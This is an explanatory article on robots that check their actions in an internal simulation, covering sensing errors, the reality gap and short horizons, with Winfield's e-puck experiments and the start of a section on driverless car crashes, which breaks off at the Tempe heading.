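# Errors in a robot's internal simulation: sensor noise, the reality gap and short horizons

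## How a robot tests an action in simulation, and three ways the test goes wrong

Some robots choose their next movement with the help of an internal simulation, which models the robot and its surroundings to predict the result of an action. Before driving forward, for example, the robot simulates the movement. If the simulated robot hits a wall or falls into a stairwell, the real robot rules out that movement and chooses another. Engineers have long used simulators to develop control software before running it on hardware. With an internal simulation, the robot runs the simulator itself while operating and restarts it repeatedly from the latest sensor readings.

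Safety engineers normally begin with a hazard analysis, an attempt to list everything that could go wrong. A robot that simulates its actions before taking them doesn't need such a list. It can encounter an arrangement of people, walls and holes that no designer foresaw and still rule out a turn that would end badly. Its safety then depends on its predictions, which can be wrong for several different reasons.

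In *Robots with Internal Models*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) set out a design for a robot that tests its actions in simulation, with a short list of reasons the test can go wrong. He cites two precedents from 2006. A four-legged robot by Bongard and colleagues simulated its own body but not its surroundings. Work by Vaughan and Zuluaga was perhaps the first experiment in which a robot simulated both and so avoided unsafe actions. Winfield's design turned the idea into a general safety mechanism, and most robots that work this way share its weaknesses, whatever simulator they use.

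### The loop

The robot first senses its surroundings with a component that Winfield calls the object tracker-localiser. This component tracks the positions of nearby walls, holes and moving things, and works out where the robot is among them. It also estimates the speed and direction of anything that moves. The robot uses these data to set its world model, the simulated copy of the surroundings. Every simulated run in this round starts from the same initial state, which consists of the positions, headings and speeds at that moment.

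The world model contains a robot model with simulated wheels or legs and virtual sensors that correspond to the real ones. The robot model runs a copy of the real robot's control software because a robot may adjust an action partway through. If the real robot sees an obstacle, it may brake or swerve, and the simulated robot should do the same at the same point.

The simulator now runs one candidate action, one of the actions the robot could take next, from the initial state for a fixed length of simulated time, called the horizon. Each such run is a rollout. During the rollout, the simulator detects collisions using a contact model, a set of rules for calculating whether two bodies touch and what forces result. At the end, it records how far the robot moved and whether the robot hit anything. It then resets to the same initial state and runs the next candidate.

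A consequence evaluator judges the results by a rule, the simplest being that every collision is unsafe. In Winfield's example a robot has a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead, and four candidate actions:

| Candidate action | Simulated movement | Simulated outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Collision | Robot hits the wall |
| Ahead | 10 cm | Collision | Robot falls into the hole |
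| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision | Robot safe |
| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision | Robot safe |

The fall counts as a collision because the world model simulates the robot hitting the bottom of the hole. The evaluator passes the two safe actions to the controller, which picks "ahead right" because it brings the robot closer to its destination. Then the loop starts again with fresh sensor data. If every candidate action ends in a collision, a yes-or-no rule leaves the controller with nothing to choose from. Winfield therefore suggests grading the danger from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with perhaps 4 for a low-speed bump, so that the robot can take the least dangerous action.

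The evaluator runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and never steers the robot itself. It only removes actions from the list, which is why Winfield holds that adding it cannot make a robot less safe.

The term "internal model" already had a different meaning in control engineering, and the two are easy to confuse. To hold a motor at a set speed, an engineer writes equations for the motor, typically first-order linear differential equations, and designs a controller around them. Those equations describe little besides the motor. They include the surroundings only as disturbances, such as a push of unknown origin but limited strength, and have no term for a hole in the floor. An internal simulation does include the hole, at a definite place, and the simulated robot can fall into it. Including the hole makes the method useful for safety, but it also means the simulation can put the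 hole in the wrong place.

Testing actions in simulation takes computing time. Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) describes a working version on small wheeled robots that tested about 30 candidate actions every half second, each over roughly 70 cm of motion. *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2022) gives the typical horizon as 10 seconds. Thirty rollouts of 10 seconds come to 300 seconds of simulated time, so the simulator has to run 600 times faster than real time to finish them in half a second. A robot's simulation budget is the total simulated time it can compute between two decisions. A simple two-dimensional simulator on a laptop could run fast enough, but a detailed one may be far too slow. Winfield cites a simulation of a humanoid with human-like anatomy that ran at about a quarter of real time on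 workstation hardware. At that rate, 300 seconds of simulated time would take 20 minutes to compute.

### Three causes of a wrong verdict

The evaluator can misclassify an action in two ways. If it classifies a dangerous action as safe, a false-safe verdict, the controller may carry the action out. It can also classify a safe action as dangerous, a false-unsafe verdict, and the robot then loses an option it could have used. In Winfield's account, this second error only makes the robot more cautious.

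Winfield lists three causes of wrong verdicts:

1. The robot fails to perceive its environment, or the objects in it, accurately, because of sensor limitations or sensor noise for example, and therefore initialises the world model incorrectly.
2. Because of limits in the simulation's fidelity (the reality gap), the robot model fails to sense, virtually, an object that stands correctly in the world model, or fails to collide, virtually, with an object.
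3. The simulated time is too short, so the run does not go far enough ahead to encounter the hazard.

We can tell the three errors apart by imagining each one corrected separately. If starting the simulator from the true initial state would correct the test's judgment of the action, the error came from sensing. If running the same simulator for longer would correct it, the horizon was too short. Any remaining error is due to the reality gap, which is the difference between what the simulator predicts from the true initial state and what actually happens when the robot takes the same action from that state.

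That definition is a little wider than Winfield's, which concerns the gap between real sensors and actuators and their idealised versions in simulation. It needs to be wider to cover errors in predicting people. Suppose the tracker measures a pedestrian's speed and direction perfectly and the simulator continues the pedestrian along the same line, but the pedestrian turns round. The prediction is wrong even though the sensing was right, the virtual sensors and the contact model worked correctly, and the horizon was long enough. The wider definition counts this error as part of the reality gap, and Winfield's chapter allows for such cases by introducing the list with the words "including at least".

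Winfield also argues that bad sensing should not count against the method, since no robot or animal perceives perfectly. This is partly fair, but a robot that simulates projects a sensor reading several seconds into the future, and some errors grow much larger over that time. A robot that merely reacts avoids this growth because it uses the reading only for the present moment.

### One hole, three false-safe verdicts

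For example, a round robot 6 cm across is moving at 0.1 m/s towards a round hole 10 cm across. The hole's near edge is 0.6 m away and its centre is on the robot's line of travel. The candidate action, "go ahead", would put the robot in the hole after 6 seconds, so the right verdict is "unsafe". If the robot falls whenever any part of its body crosses the rim, it can pass safely only when the hole's centre is more than 8 cm to one side of its line of travel (3 cm for half the robot plus 5 cm for half the hole).

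The first error comes from sensing. The robot's camera sits slightly crooked on its mount, so every bearing comes out 8 degrees too far to the left. At the distance of the hole's centre, 0.65 m, that is about 9 cm. The world model therefore places the hole 9 cm too far left, and over a horizon of 10 seconds the simulated robot drives past it with a centimetre to spare. The evaluator wrongly passes "go ahead", because the simulator ran correctly on an incorrect scene. The same crooked camera could also produce a false-unsafe verdict, since a harmless hole 9 cm to the right of the robot's path would appear directly in front of the robot in the world model.

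The simulator can also be at fault, even when the camera is straight and the world model has the hole in the right place. For example, the simulator might register holes only through a virtual floor sensor, a simulated beam pointing downwards, which was programmed to return a normal floor reading everywhere. The simulated robot then fails to detect the hole, the simulator records no fall, and "go ahead" passes the test. Or the contact model might compare the robot's outline with walls and other robots but have no rule for missing floor, so the simulated robot crosses the hole as if it were solid floor.

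A virtual sensor can also cause errors by being more reliable than the real one. If the robot's controller stops it whenever the floor sensor detects an edge, a flawless virtual sensor will stop the simulated robot every time, and the evaluator will classify "go ahead" as safe. But a real sensor with dust on it might miss the edge on one approach in ten. This is the reverse of the failure Winfield describes, because the simulated robot detects something the real robot does not, but both failures result in an unsafe action being classified as safe.

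Finally, suppose sensing and the simulator are both perfect, but the horizon is 5 seconds. At 0.1 m/s, the simulated robot covers 0.5 m. The simulation ends with the robot undamaged and 10 cm short of the hole, so the evaluator passes the action. If the evaluator's rule counts collisions, a short horizon can only make an action look safer than it is, because ending a run early can hide a collision but cannot add one.

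Repeating the test affects the three faults differently. If the robot tests its actions every half second, it moves 5 cm between tests. A second and a half after the first wrong verdict, the hole is 0.45 m away and the 5-second run reaches past the rim, so the verdict changes to "unsafe" more than four seconds before the robot would reach the hole. The crooked camera's error also shrinks as the robot approaches, because 8 degrees spans less sideways distance at closer range. Once the centre of the hole is within about 57 cm, the simulated robot clips the rim. Other sensing errors do not shrink like this. A robot that locates the hole from a map and misjudges its own position by 9 cm may carry the same error into every test. A simulator with no rule for missing floor will return "safe" at any distance, until the robot falls in. Repeating the test also doesn't help a robot that cannot take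 the action back, such as one that has already jumped.

### How errors grow with simulated time

If the simulator puts a hole in the wrong place, that error stays the same size for the whole run. Other errors grow during the run, at a rate that depends on what the simulator has wrong.

If the robot's real speed differs from its simulated speed by δv, the distance between the two after t seconds is δv × t, which grows linearly. A heading error does much the same sideways: a robot that travels at speed v in a direction wrong by an angle δθ is off its simulated line by v × t × sin δθ. An error δa in acceleration is worse, because it first builds up an error in speed, and the speed error then builds up an error in position. The result is ½ × δa × t², so that twice the time brings four times the error. For the robot moving at 0.1 m/s:

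| What the simulator has wrong | Error after 1 s | After 5 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, by 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| Speed, by 0.01 m/s | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| Heading, by 5 degrees | 0.9 cm | 4.4 cm | 8.7 cm |
| Acceleration, by 0.01 m/s² | 0.5 cm | 12.5 cm | 50 cm |

The acceleration error is the smallest of the four after one second and by far the largest after ten. So an engineer who checks a simulator only over short runs can overestimate its accuracy.

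A craft that tracks its position from its own accelerometers accumulates errors by the same rule. USAFA ECE's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course page, gives the example of an accelerometer that reads 0.02 m/s² too high. After a minute without outside correction, the position estimate is 36 m off. The page also explains that if the speed error is random noise that keeps changing sign, the errors partly cancel, and the typical position error grows only with the square root of time.

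In an internal simulation, acceleration errors usually come from forces that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. For example, path planners often treat a car as a bicycle whose wheels roll exactly where they point, but real tyres slip sideways. In *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization*, Lyu and Liu (2026) compared this simple model with a fuller one that includes tyre forces. At 15 m/s on a bend with a radius of about 67 m, the fuller model ended up 1.04 m further out after 1.5 seconds, which is a large error relative to the width of a lane. By the quadratic rule, doubling the horizon should have quadrupled the drift. It roughly tripled, to 3.13 m at 3 seconds, because the tyre forces settle after the first moments and the remaining error in acceleration is smaller. Both vehicles were simulated, so these figures measure the gap between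 two models.

### A general bound

The rules above take one error at a time and assume that nothing in the surroundings enlarges it, but often something does. For example, two rollouts that differ by a millimetre as the robot brushes the corner of a table may end on opposite sides of the table. A more general formula accounts for this and combines sensing errors with simulator errors.

Cut the rollout into equal time steps and let e be the distance between the simulated state and the real one. Two things happen to e in each step. The distance already there stretches or shrinks by some factor, at most L. And the simulator adds a fresh error of its own, at most ε, which it would make even from a perfectly correct state. After one step, then, the error is at most L e_0 + ε. After two steps it is at most L² e_0 + Lε + ε, because the fresh error from the first step has itself gone through the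 stretching. Carrying on to T steps and adding up the powers of L gives

e_T ≤ L^T e_0 + ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

where

- e_T is the distance between the simulated and the real state at the end of the run;
- e_0 is the error in the initial state, which is to say the sensing error;
- ε is the largest error the simulator adds in a single step, its share of the reality gap;
- L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action;
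- T is the horizon, counted in steps.

If L is 1, the fraction is undefined and the sum is e_0 + Tε. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, state the bound in this form and describe it as classical in spirit. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for both random and predictable worlds. They assumed a correct initial state, so only the ε term remains. They also showed that L can be the smaller of the simulator's and the real world's values, and that the error can reach the bound in predictable linear systems.

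Suppose the sensing error e_0 is 1 cm, the simulator adds ε = 0.1 cm of error per step, the run lasts T = 20 steps, and L = 1.1, so that any existing error can grow by a tenth at each step. Then L^T = 1.1^20, or about 6.73, and the sensing error can grow to 6.73 cm. The simulator's errors contribute another 0.1 × 5.73 / 0.1 = 5.73 cm, for a total of about 12.5 cm. With L = 1 the total would be 3 cm. With L = 0.9 it would stay at 1 cm however long the run, because each step removes as much of the old error as the simulator adds.

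L therefore matters a great deal, and it depends more on the situation than on the software. A robot rolling over open floor has an L near 1. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes an L above 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for contact-heavy tasks, such as handling objects.

Bhand and Joshi measured how quickly nearby states moved apart in neural networks that had learned to predict two standard toy problems, a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. Over 20 steps, 95 per cent of the sampled pairs of states moved apart by less than a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.5 for the pendulum and about 3 for the cart. A factor of 3 over 20 steps corresponds to an L of about 1.06, which would reduce the 12.5 cm in the example to under 7 cm. An L of 1.1 is therefore on the high side for smooth motion like this.

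At the rim of a hole, however, no finite L works. A robot that passes just outside the rim drives on, while one that passes just inside falls, and no fixed factor relates the tiny difference before to the large difference after. The bound can describe the robot's approach but not its fall, because it holds only while the real and simulated paths both stay in a region where L is valid. *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* (2026) states this condition for the same formula.

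### What a longer horizon does

The horizon must be long enough for the simulated robot to reach the hazard. This condition is separate from the error terms in the bound. In the hole example, any run longer than 6 seconds meets it. But a longer run also increases T, the exponent on L, which amplifies both the sensing error and the simulator's errors when L is above 1. When L is exactly 1, the sensing error stays the same, but the simulator's errors still add up at each step.

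If each step lasts a quarter of a second, the 5-second run that stopped short of the hole takes 20 steps, and the error bound at its end is 12.5 cm. The simulated robot needs 24 steps to reach the rim, and by then the bound is nearly 19 cm. At 40 steps, or 10 seconds, it is about 90 cm. An error of 8 cm is enough to turn a direct hit on the hole into a miss, and the bound passes 8 cm at the sixteenth step, when the simulated robot has gone only 40 cm. With these numbers, no horizon long enough to reach the hole from 60 cm away can guarantee a correct prediction of whether the robot will hit it.

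A longer horizon also takes more computing time. If each rollout lasts twice as long, the robot has to test half as many candidate actions, decide half as often, or use a cruder simulator that runs twice as fast but has a larger ε. Winfield treats fidelity and simulated time as separate design problems, but on a robot with a fixed computer, increasing one leaves less computing time for the other.

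The robot in this example avoids the hole because it keeps taking new sensor readings. Each time the loop restarts, the error returns to the sensor's 1 cm, and the robot is closer to the hole. From about 37 cm away, the robot can reach the rim in simulation within 15 steps, with the error bound still under 8 cm. At 0.1 m/s, it then has nearly four seconds to stop.

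## The e-puck experiments: all three errors in one small robot

Winfield's design first ran on real robots in 2014, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Christian Blum, a doctoral student visiting from the Humboldt University of Berlin, programmed it for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot designed for teaching. An e-puck moves at up to about 0.1 m/s, and its eight infrared sensors detect obstacles only within a few centimetres. The Bristol and Berlin researchers tested the robot near a hole, in a crowded corridor and facing another robot of the same kind, and they encountered every error on Winfield's list.

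### The simulation budget

The e-puck's internal simulation used Stage, an open-source two-dimensional simulator. According to the Player Project's *The Stage Robot Simulator*, Stage uses simple models of sensors and motors that need little computation. It is designed to be just realistic enough for users to move control software between simulated robots and real ones. Even so, it needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so the researchers ran it on a laptop that exchanged data with the robot over WiFi.

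Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, divided the budget of 300 simulated seconds per decision into 30 rollouts of 10 seconds, one for each candidate action. Each action was a drive to one point on a six-by-five grid covering a square metre of floor. The robot could travel up to a metre in each rollout.

The grid is coarse, with 20 to 25 cm between neighbouring points. Halving the spacing would give 11 by 9 points, or 99 candidates, and each rollout could then last only about 3 seconds, in which the robot travels 30 cm.

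### Avoiding a hole and rescuing other robots

The hole was a virtual 60 cm square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 m. The robot didn't have to find it, because the researchers had written the hole's position into the world model. A motion-capture system, whose cameras follow reflective markers on top of each robot, supplied the positions and headings of everything that moved. Every rollout therefore started from very nearly the true state.

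In the first trials the robot was alone, and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It steered round the hole every time. The researchers then added a second e-puck as a "proxy human", which drove straight towards the hole. The proxy could not detect the hole and swerved only for obstacles that its infrared sensors picked up. The robot predicted the proxy's movement by assuming it would continue in a straight line at its current speed. When a rollout ended with the proxy in the hole, the robot's scoring changed to favour grid points close to the proxy. In every run, the robot successfully drove into the proxy's path, causing it to swerve away from the hole, and then went back to its own route.

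The straight-line prediction was slightly wrong, since a real e-puck doesn't drive perfectly straight. Winfield and colleagues report that the half-second updates made up for this as the robot approached the proxy.

A third e-puck made the task much harder, because two proxies now headed for the hole from equal distances and the robot had no rule for choosing between them. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that the robot saved one proxy in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs.

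The simulation correctly predicted that both proxies were heading for the hole, so wrong predictions don't explain the 14 failures. From the videos, Winfield traced them to what he called dithering: the robot set off towards one proxy, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed to reach either. In one such run it detected both dangers 5.7 seconds after the start, and by 10.5 seconds it could no longer reach either proxy. It made nine or ten decisions in between. Starting afresh every half second had kept the prediction errors small when there was one proxy to save, but with two it also let the robot keep changing its choice. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports the same problem in later trials with humanoid NAO robots, where the rescuing robot started towards one proxy and then switched to the other in three of five trials.

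The robot's successes were partly due to noise. In a perfectly symmetrical arena it would have had no reason to prefer either proxy, but real robots never start from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. By a rough calculation, a lead of 1 cm could be enough to break the tie. The proxies moved at about 7 cm/s, so with a 10-second horizon the simulation first predicted a fall when a proxy was about 70 cm from the hole. A proxy with a 1 cm lead reached that distance a seventh of a second before the other. The robot tested its actions only every half second, so the chance of a test falling in that gap was 2 in 7. When one did, the robot detected only one proxy in danger and had at least half a second to set off towards it before the simulation predicted that the other would fall. A lead of 3.5 cm would have guaranteed a test in the gap.

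Once the robot had saved one proxy, it sometimes had time to reach the other. The researchers could have programmed a rule to break the tie, but chose not to, because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide whom a robot rescues first.

### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested whether the method made a robot safer among moving obstacles. One e-puck had to drive 2 m along a corridor 1 m wide while five others wandered in it at 60 to 80 per cent of full speed. An action counted as safe if no other robot came within 22 cm during the rollout. The main measure was the danger ratio, the share of each run during which another robot was actually within 22 cm.

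For comparison, the same robot drove the corridor without an internal simulation. It headed straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something. Both versions faced the same random starting arrangements, and the researchers assigned each e-puck's role at random so that a quirk in one machine wouldn't favour either version. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times purely in simulation. For the version with an internal simulation, the latter meant that a simulated robot ran a simulation of its own.

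| Mean per run | Real robots, without internal simulation | Real robots, with it | Simulated robots, without internal simulation | Simulated robots, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Rollouts per decision | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

On real robots the danger ratio fell by more than 90 per cent, but the robot drove 37 per cent further and took 61 per cent longer. Other robots make detours of similar size. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a planner that took account of where pedestrians were heading drove an average of 18.75 m through dense crowds, compared with 14.43 m for a planner that didn't.

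Two later summaries overstate the corridor result. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield wrote that the likelihood of another robot entering the safety radius "falls to zero", and Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) gives the mean danger ratio as zero. The mean was 2.0 per cent on real robots and 0.3 per cent in simulation. The standard deviation on the real robots was 3.5 percentage points, larger than the mean, which suggests that many runs were at or near zero and a few were much worse. Zero may be about right for a typical run, but it leaves out the few bad runs that a safety mechanism is meant to prevent.

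With an internal simulation, the danger ratio was 0.3 per cent in purely simulated runs and 2.0 per cent on real robots. The difference, about half a second of danger per run, gives a rough idea of how much danger imperfect prediction added. In the purely simulated runs, Stage generated both the robot's predictions and the events it was predicting, so there was no reality gap. On real robots, the predictions could fail. Without an internal simulation, the real and simulated danger ratios did not differ significantly.

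The comparison with the robot that only reacted is not entirely fair, because the two robots had different information. Blum and colleagues deliberately set the safety distance well beyond the range of the infrared sensors, so the reactive robot couldn't detect most of the intrusions that counted against it. The robot with the internal simulation received the other robots' positions from the motion-capture system. A reactive robot with the same tracking data might have done much better than 25 per cent, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of simulating from that of knowing where the other robots were.

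In the corridor, testing a drive to every point of a grid over the whole arena would have used the entire 300-second simulation budget. The robot therefore considered only destinations inside an "attention area" around it, which reached further ahead than behind. It then ran about nine rollouts per decision, which would take up less than half the budget even at 15 seconds each. The robot also didn't simulate other robots outside this area. This could in principle hide a real danger, because two e-pucks driving towards each other can close a gap of 1.8 m in 10 seconds, and the arena was only 2.2 m long.

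### A tracking system three degrees out

To measure prediction accuracy, Blum and colleagues let six e-pucks drive around for 489 seconds and compared their recorded paths with rollouts of various lengths. The typical prediction error grew linearly with rollout length. The recorded paths also did not line up with the arena walls, because the motion-capture system had been calibrated with a hand-placed floor plate that left its axes rotated by about 3 degrees and slightly off-centre. The researchers thought this misalignment was the most probable cause of the error growth, and that it mattered far more than any inaccuracy in the simulator.

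A heading error of three degrees shifts the robot's predicted position sideways by about 5 cm for every metre travelled, since sin 3° is 0.052. If an e-puck drove parallel to a wall at top speed, the world model would place it about 5 cm too close to the wall or too far from it after a 10-second rollout, and about 8 cm off after 15 seconds.

This is a sensing error, and fresh measurements every half second could not remove it because they all came from the same rotated system. It seems to have had little effect, probably because one system tracked all six robots, so the rotation left the distances between them unchanged. Only the walls, which the researchers had entered separately, were in the wrong place relative to the robots, and the danger ratio did not include walls. The error could still have affected the result indirectly when another robot turned away from a wall. If the simulated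 wall was 5 cm too close, a robot driving at 7 cm/s would turn about 0.7 seconds too early in the rollout.

### Simulated robots stuck on walls

Virtual infrared sensors determined when the simulated robots turned away from walls and from each other. The researchers adjusted these sensors until the simulated robots turned at the same rate and in the same arcs as real ones. As a side effect, in long rollouts a simulated robot occasionally drove up to a wall and stayed there or, more rarely, got stuck against another robot. The virtual sensors probably responded too weakly, but the researchers could not fix this while keeping the paths realistic.

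Winfield's list includes almost exactly this fault, which could make the verdict wrong in either direction. If a wandering robot gets stuck on a wall in the simulation while the real one turns round and drives into the path of the robot choosing an action, an unsafe action looks safe. If the real one drives away and leaves the path clear, the simulation shows an obstacle that is no longer there. The robot choosing an action could also get stuck in a rollout of that action, and the action would still pass, because the safety rule applied to other robots and not to walls.

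Small irregularities in the robots' movements and in the measurements prevented the problem in the real experiments. It occurred in 10 to 20 per cent of the purely simulated runs, and the researchers discarded those runs before calculating their results. They argue that the statistics are still valid, but the danger ratio of 0.3 per cent describes only the runs in which the virtual sensors worked. It might have been higher if the other runs had been included.

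Running times also differed between Stage and reality. Without an internal simulation, real and simulated robots drove the same 1.93 m, but the real ones took 19.6 seconds, averaging 9.8 cm/s, and the simulated ones took 25.3 seconds, averaging 7.6 cm/s. If every rollout had been that slow, the predicted position would have been 22 cm behind the real one after 10 seconds, which is the entire safety distance. Such an error in ordinary driving would be about four times the effect of the misaligned axes and would have dominated the comparison with the recorded paths. So the simulated robots more likely lost time while manoeuvring around the others, when their paths depended on the virtual sensors.

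### Horizons from 7.5 to 15 seconds

A short horizon leaves the robot too little time to get out of the way. Blum and colleagues found that a long one also causes problems. Prediction errors grow, and the further ahead the robot simulates, the more likely another robot is to come within 22 cm at some point in the rollout. With an unlimited horizon, almost every action would end in danger and the robot would be, in their word, paralysed.

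To see how quickly this happens, suppose that in every simulated second an action has a 5 per cent chance of bringing another robot too close. Of 30 actions, about 18 would still be safe after 10 seconds, about six after 30 seconds, and one or two after a minute. After two minutes there would probably be none.

Even if these long rollouts predict the other robots' movements perfectly, they can still give the wrong verdict, because each one assumes that the robot sticks to a single action. The real robot can choose again every half second, so it would have dozens of chances to avoid a danger 40 seconds away. To account for this, the simulation would have to test sequences of actions. With 30 choices at each of the 20 decisions in a 10-second rollout, there are 30^20 possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10^29. Testing one action at a time makes the problem manageable, but it produces false-unsafe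 verdicts, which become more common as the horizon grows.

To address this, the researchers gave each candidate action its own horizon, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If the robot found no danger in a rollout, it lengthened that action's horizon by 50 per cent for the next decision. If it found danger, it shortened the horizon by 20 per cent and ran the simulation again at once.

For example, an action might lead to danger after 10 seconds and currently have a horizon of 15 seconds. The rollout reaches the danger, so the horizon shrinks to 12 seconds and then to 9.6, which is too short to reach it, and the action passes. At the next decision the horizon grows to 14.4 seconds, and the rollout reaches the danger again. The horizon never shrinks below 7.5 seconds, so the robot always rejected actions that led to danger sooner than that, and was more flexible about later dangers. As an alternative,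 the researchers suggested penalizing a danger less the further in the future it lay.

Under the corridor experiment's scoring rule, a robot would have kept moving even when every action looked dangerous. The rule scored each action for progress towards the goal and subtracted the same large penalty from every dangerous one. If all the actions carried the penalty, their ranking would stay the same, and the robot would choose the one with the most progress, as if it had no internal simulation. In Winfield's original account, a false-unsafe verdict only makes a robot more cautious, but under this rule the robot would become less cautious if it misjudged every safe action as unsafe.

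Robots that navigate among people have a similar difficulty, known as the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which the surroundings become so complex that "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. The paper argues that milder forms appear long before a complete stop, for example when a driverless car creeps across an intersection.

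Newer systems also tend to do best with a medium-length horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps for a safety filter on a simulated robot, on flat and uneven ground. All four made the robot more robust to disturbances. With 1 step, the robot failed more often under strong disturbances, and with 50 it could become too cautious, which sometimes lowered its success rate as well. The 25-step horizon gave the most consistent results. That figure comes from one robot and one task, as do the 7.5 and 15 seconds in the corridor experiment.

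### What the experiments leave untested

Motion capture removed nearly all the sensor noise a robot would normally have. Blum and colleagues give this and good calibration of the simulator as the two main reasons their real and simulated results were so similar. A robot that relied on its own camera would make larger errors. If it misjudged another e-puck's heading by 10 degrees, the predicted position would be 12 cm out after 10 seconds, more than half the safety distance. Processing the camera images would also take computing time away from the simulation. The experiments therefore show the effect of a fixed misalignment but almost nothing about random sensor noise.

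The robot also had an unusually good model of the others. All six e-pucks were of the same type, and the internal simulation ran an exact copy of the wandering robots' control software, so the robot could predict how they would turn away from a wall or from each other. The researchers compared the wandering robots to pedestrians absorbed in their phones, who don't notice others trying to avoid them. Some pedestrians do behave this way, but many notice and change course.

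### Two robots that predict each other

The pedestrian experiment replaced the inattentive robots with one that also reacted. Two e-pucks approached each other head-on, each with an internal simulation and a goal behind the other robot. Each predicted that the other would continue in a straight line, as an ordinary e-puck would. Usually one turned first and they passed without trouble. Sometimes both turned at once into each other's path and had to turn again, like two people who meet on a pavement and step the same way.

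In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield reports one such "dance" in five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) gives a rate of between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 for a later series of simulated trials. Winfield and Blackmore describe the one-in-five result as coming from real robots. That may be a mistake, because the Robohub article, published some months after Winfield's paper, reports that the experiment had only just begun to work on real e-pucks.

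The dance, like the pedestrian who unexpectedly turns round, belongs to the reality gap in the wider sense. Better sensing, a longer horizon or even a perfect model of wheels, walls and infrared sensors would not have prevented it.

Repeating the test didn't immediately help either. At each decision, both robots started from accurate positions but again predicted a straight line, so both could repeat the mistake. In one simulated trial, each robot turned five times before they got past each other. Blum and colleagues had already warned, when discussing the corridor experiment, that two such robots might in principle never reach their goals, or might end up in danger, but they thought noise would probably break the symmetry. In the trials Winfield reported, the robots always got past each other, although in September 2018 he was still trying to work out exactly how.

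A more complete model of the other robot would take far more computation. Suppose each robot simulated the other's whole decision process, including its internal simulation. In a 10-second rollout the other robot makes 20 decisions, each requiring 300 seconds of simulated time, for a total of 6,000 seconds. Thirty rollouts would take 180,000 seconds, 600 times the budget. Even then, the simulated robot would base its decisions on the assumption that the first robot drives straight on.

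It is easier to find out how the other party is likely to behave. In some versions of the rescue experiment, Winfield and his colleagues had the robot call out "danger!" to the proxy human. If the proxy answered "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and did not intervene. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that estimates from pedestrians' recent movements whether each is likely to cooperate, then uses these estimates to choose both its horizon and how much room to leave around each person. Compared with leading earlier methods, it had half as many collisions and reached its goal in 19 per cent less time. It ran out of time in only 0.8 per cent of trials, so it rarely froze.

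## Driverless car crashes that began with a wrong picture of the road

The e-pucks received their positions from motion capture, but a driverless car has to find other road users with its own sensors. After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes use the car's logs to reconstruct what its world model contained at each moment. They did this for crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023. In both, the car had a wrong picture of a person on the road. In a third case, in Phoenix in December 2023, the car probably had the right picture but made a wrong prediction.

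### In what sense a driverless car simulates

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, describes such a system in detail. Uber's test car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. When these sensors detected an object, the software calculated its heading and speed and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It placed the object in a virtual environment and generated several possible paths for it. If a predicted path crossed the one the car planned to follow, the car changed its plan or started to avoid the hazard.

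This is a simpler version of Winfield's loop. The virtual environment is the world model, the car's planned path is the candidate action, and the test for crossing paths takes the place of a contact model. The Board describes no virtual sensors, and the other road users are little more than moving shapes.

Uber's software predicted an object's path by combining a goal with the positions where the sensors had already detected the object. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be to follow the lane.

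A driverless car's world model can start from the wrong initial state, with a person missing, in the wrong place or moving at the wrong speed. Even when the initial state is right, the motion model, which is the set of rules the software uses to predict each object's path, can be wrong. An error in the motion model belongs to the reality gap. Classification errors are harder to categorise, because classification comes from the sensors but also determines which motion rules apply. They are best treated as sensing errors, since the remedy is to recognise the object correctly.

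### Tempe: a pedestrian with no history

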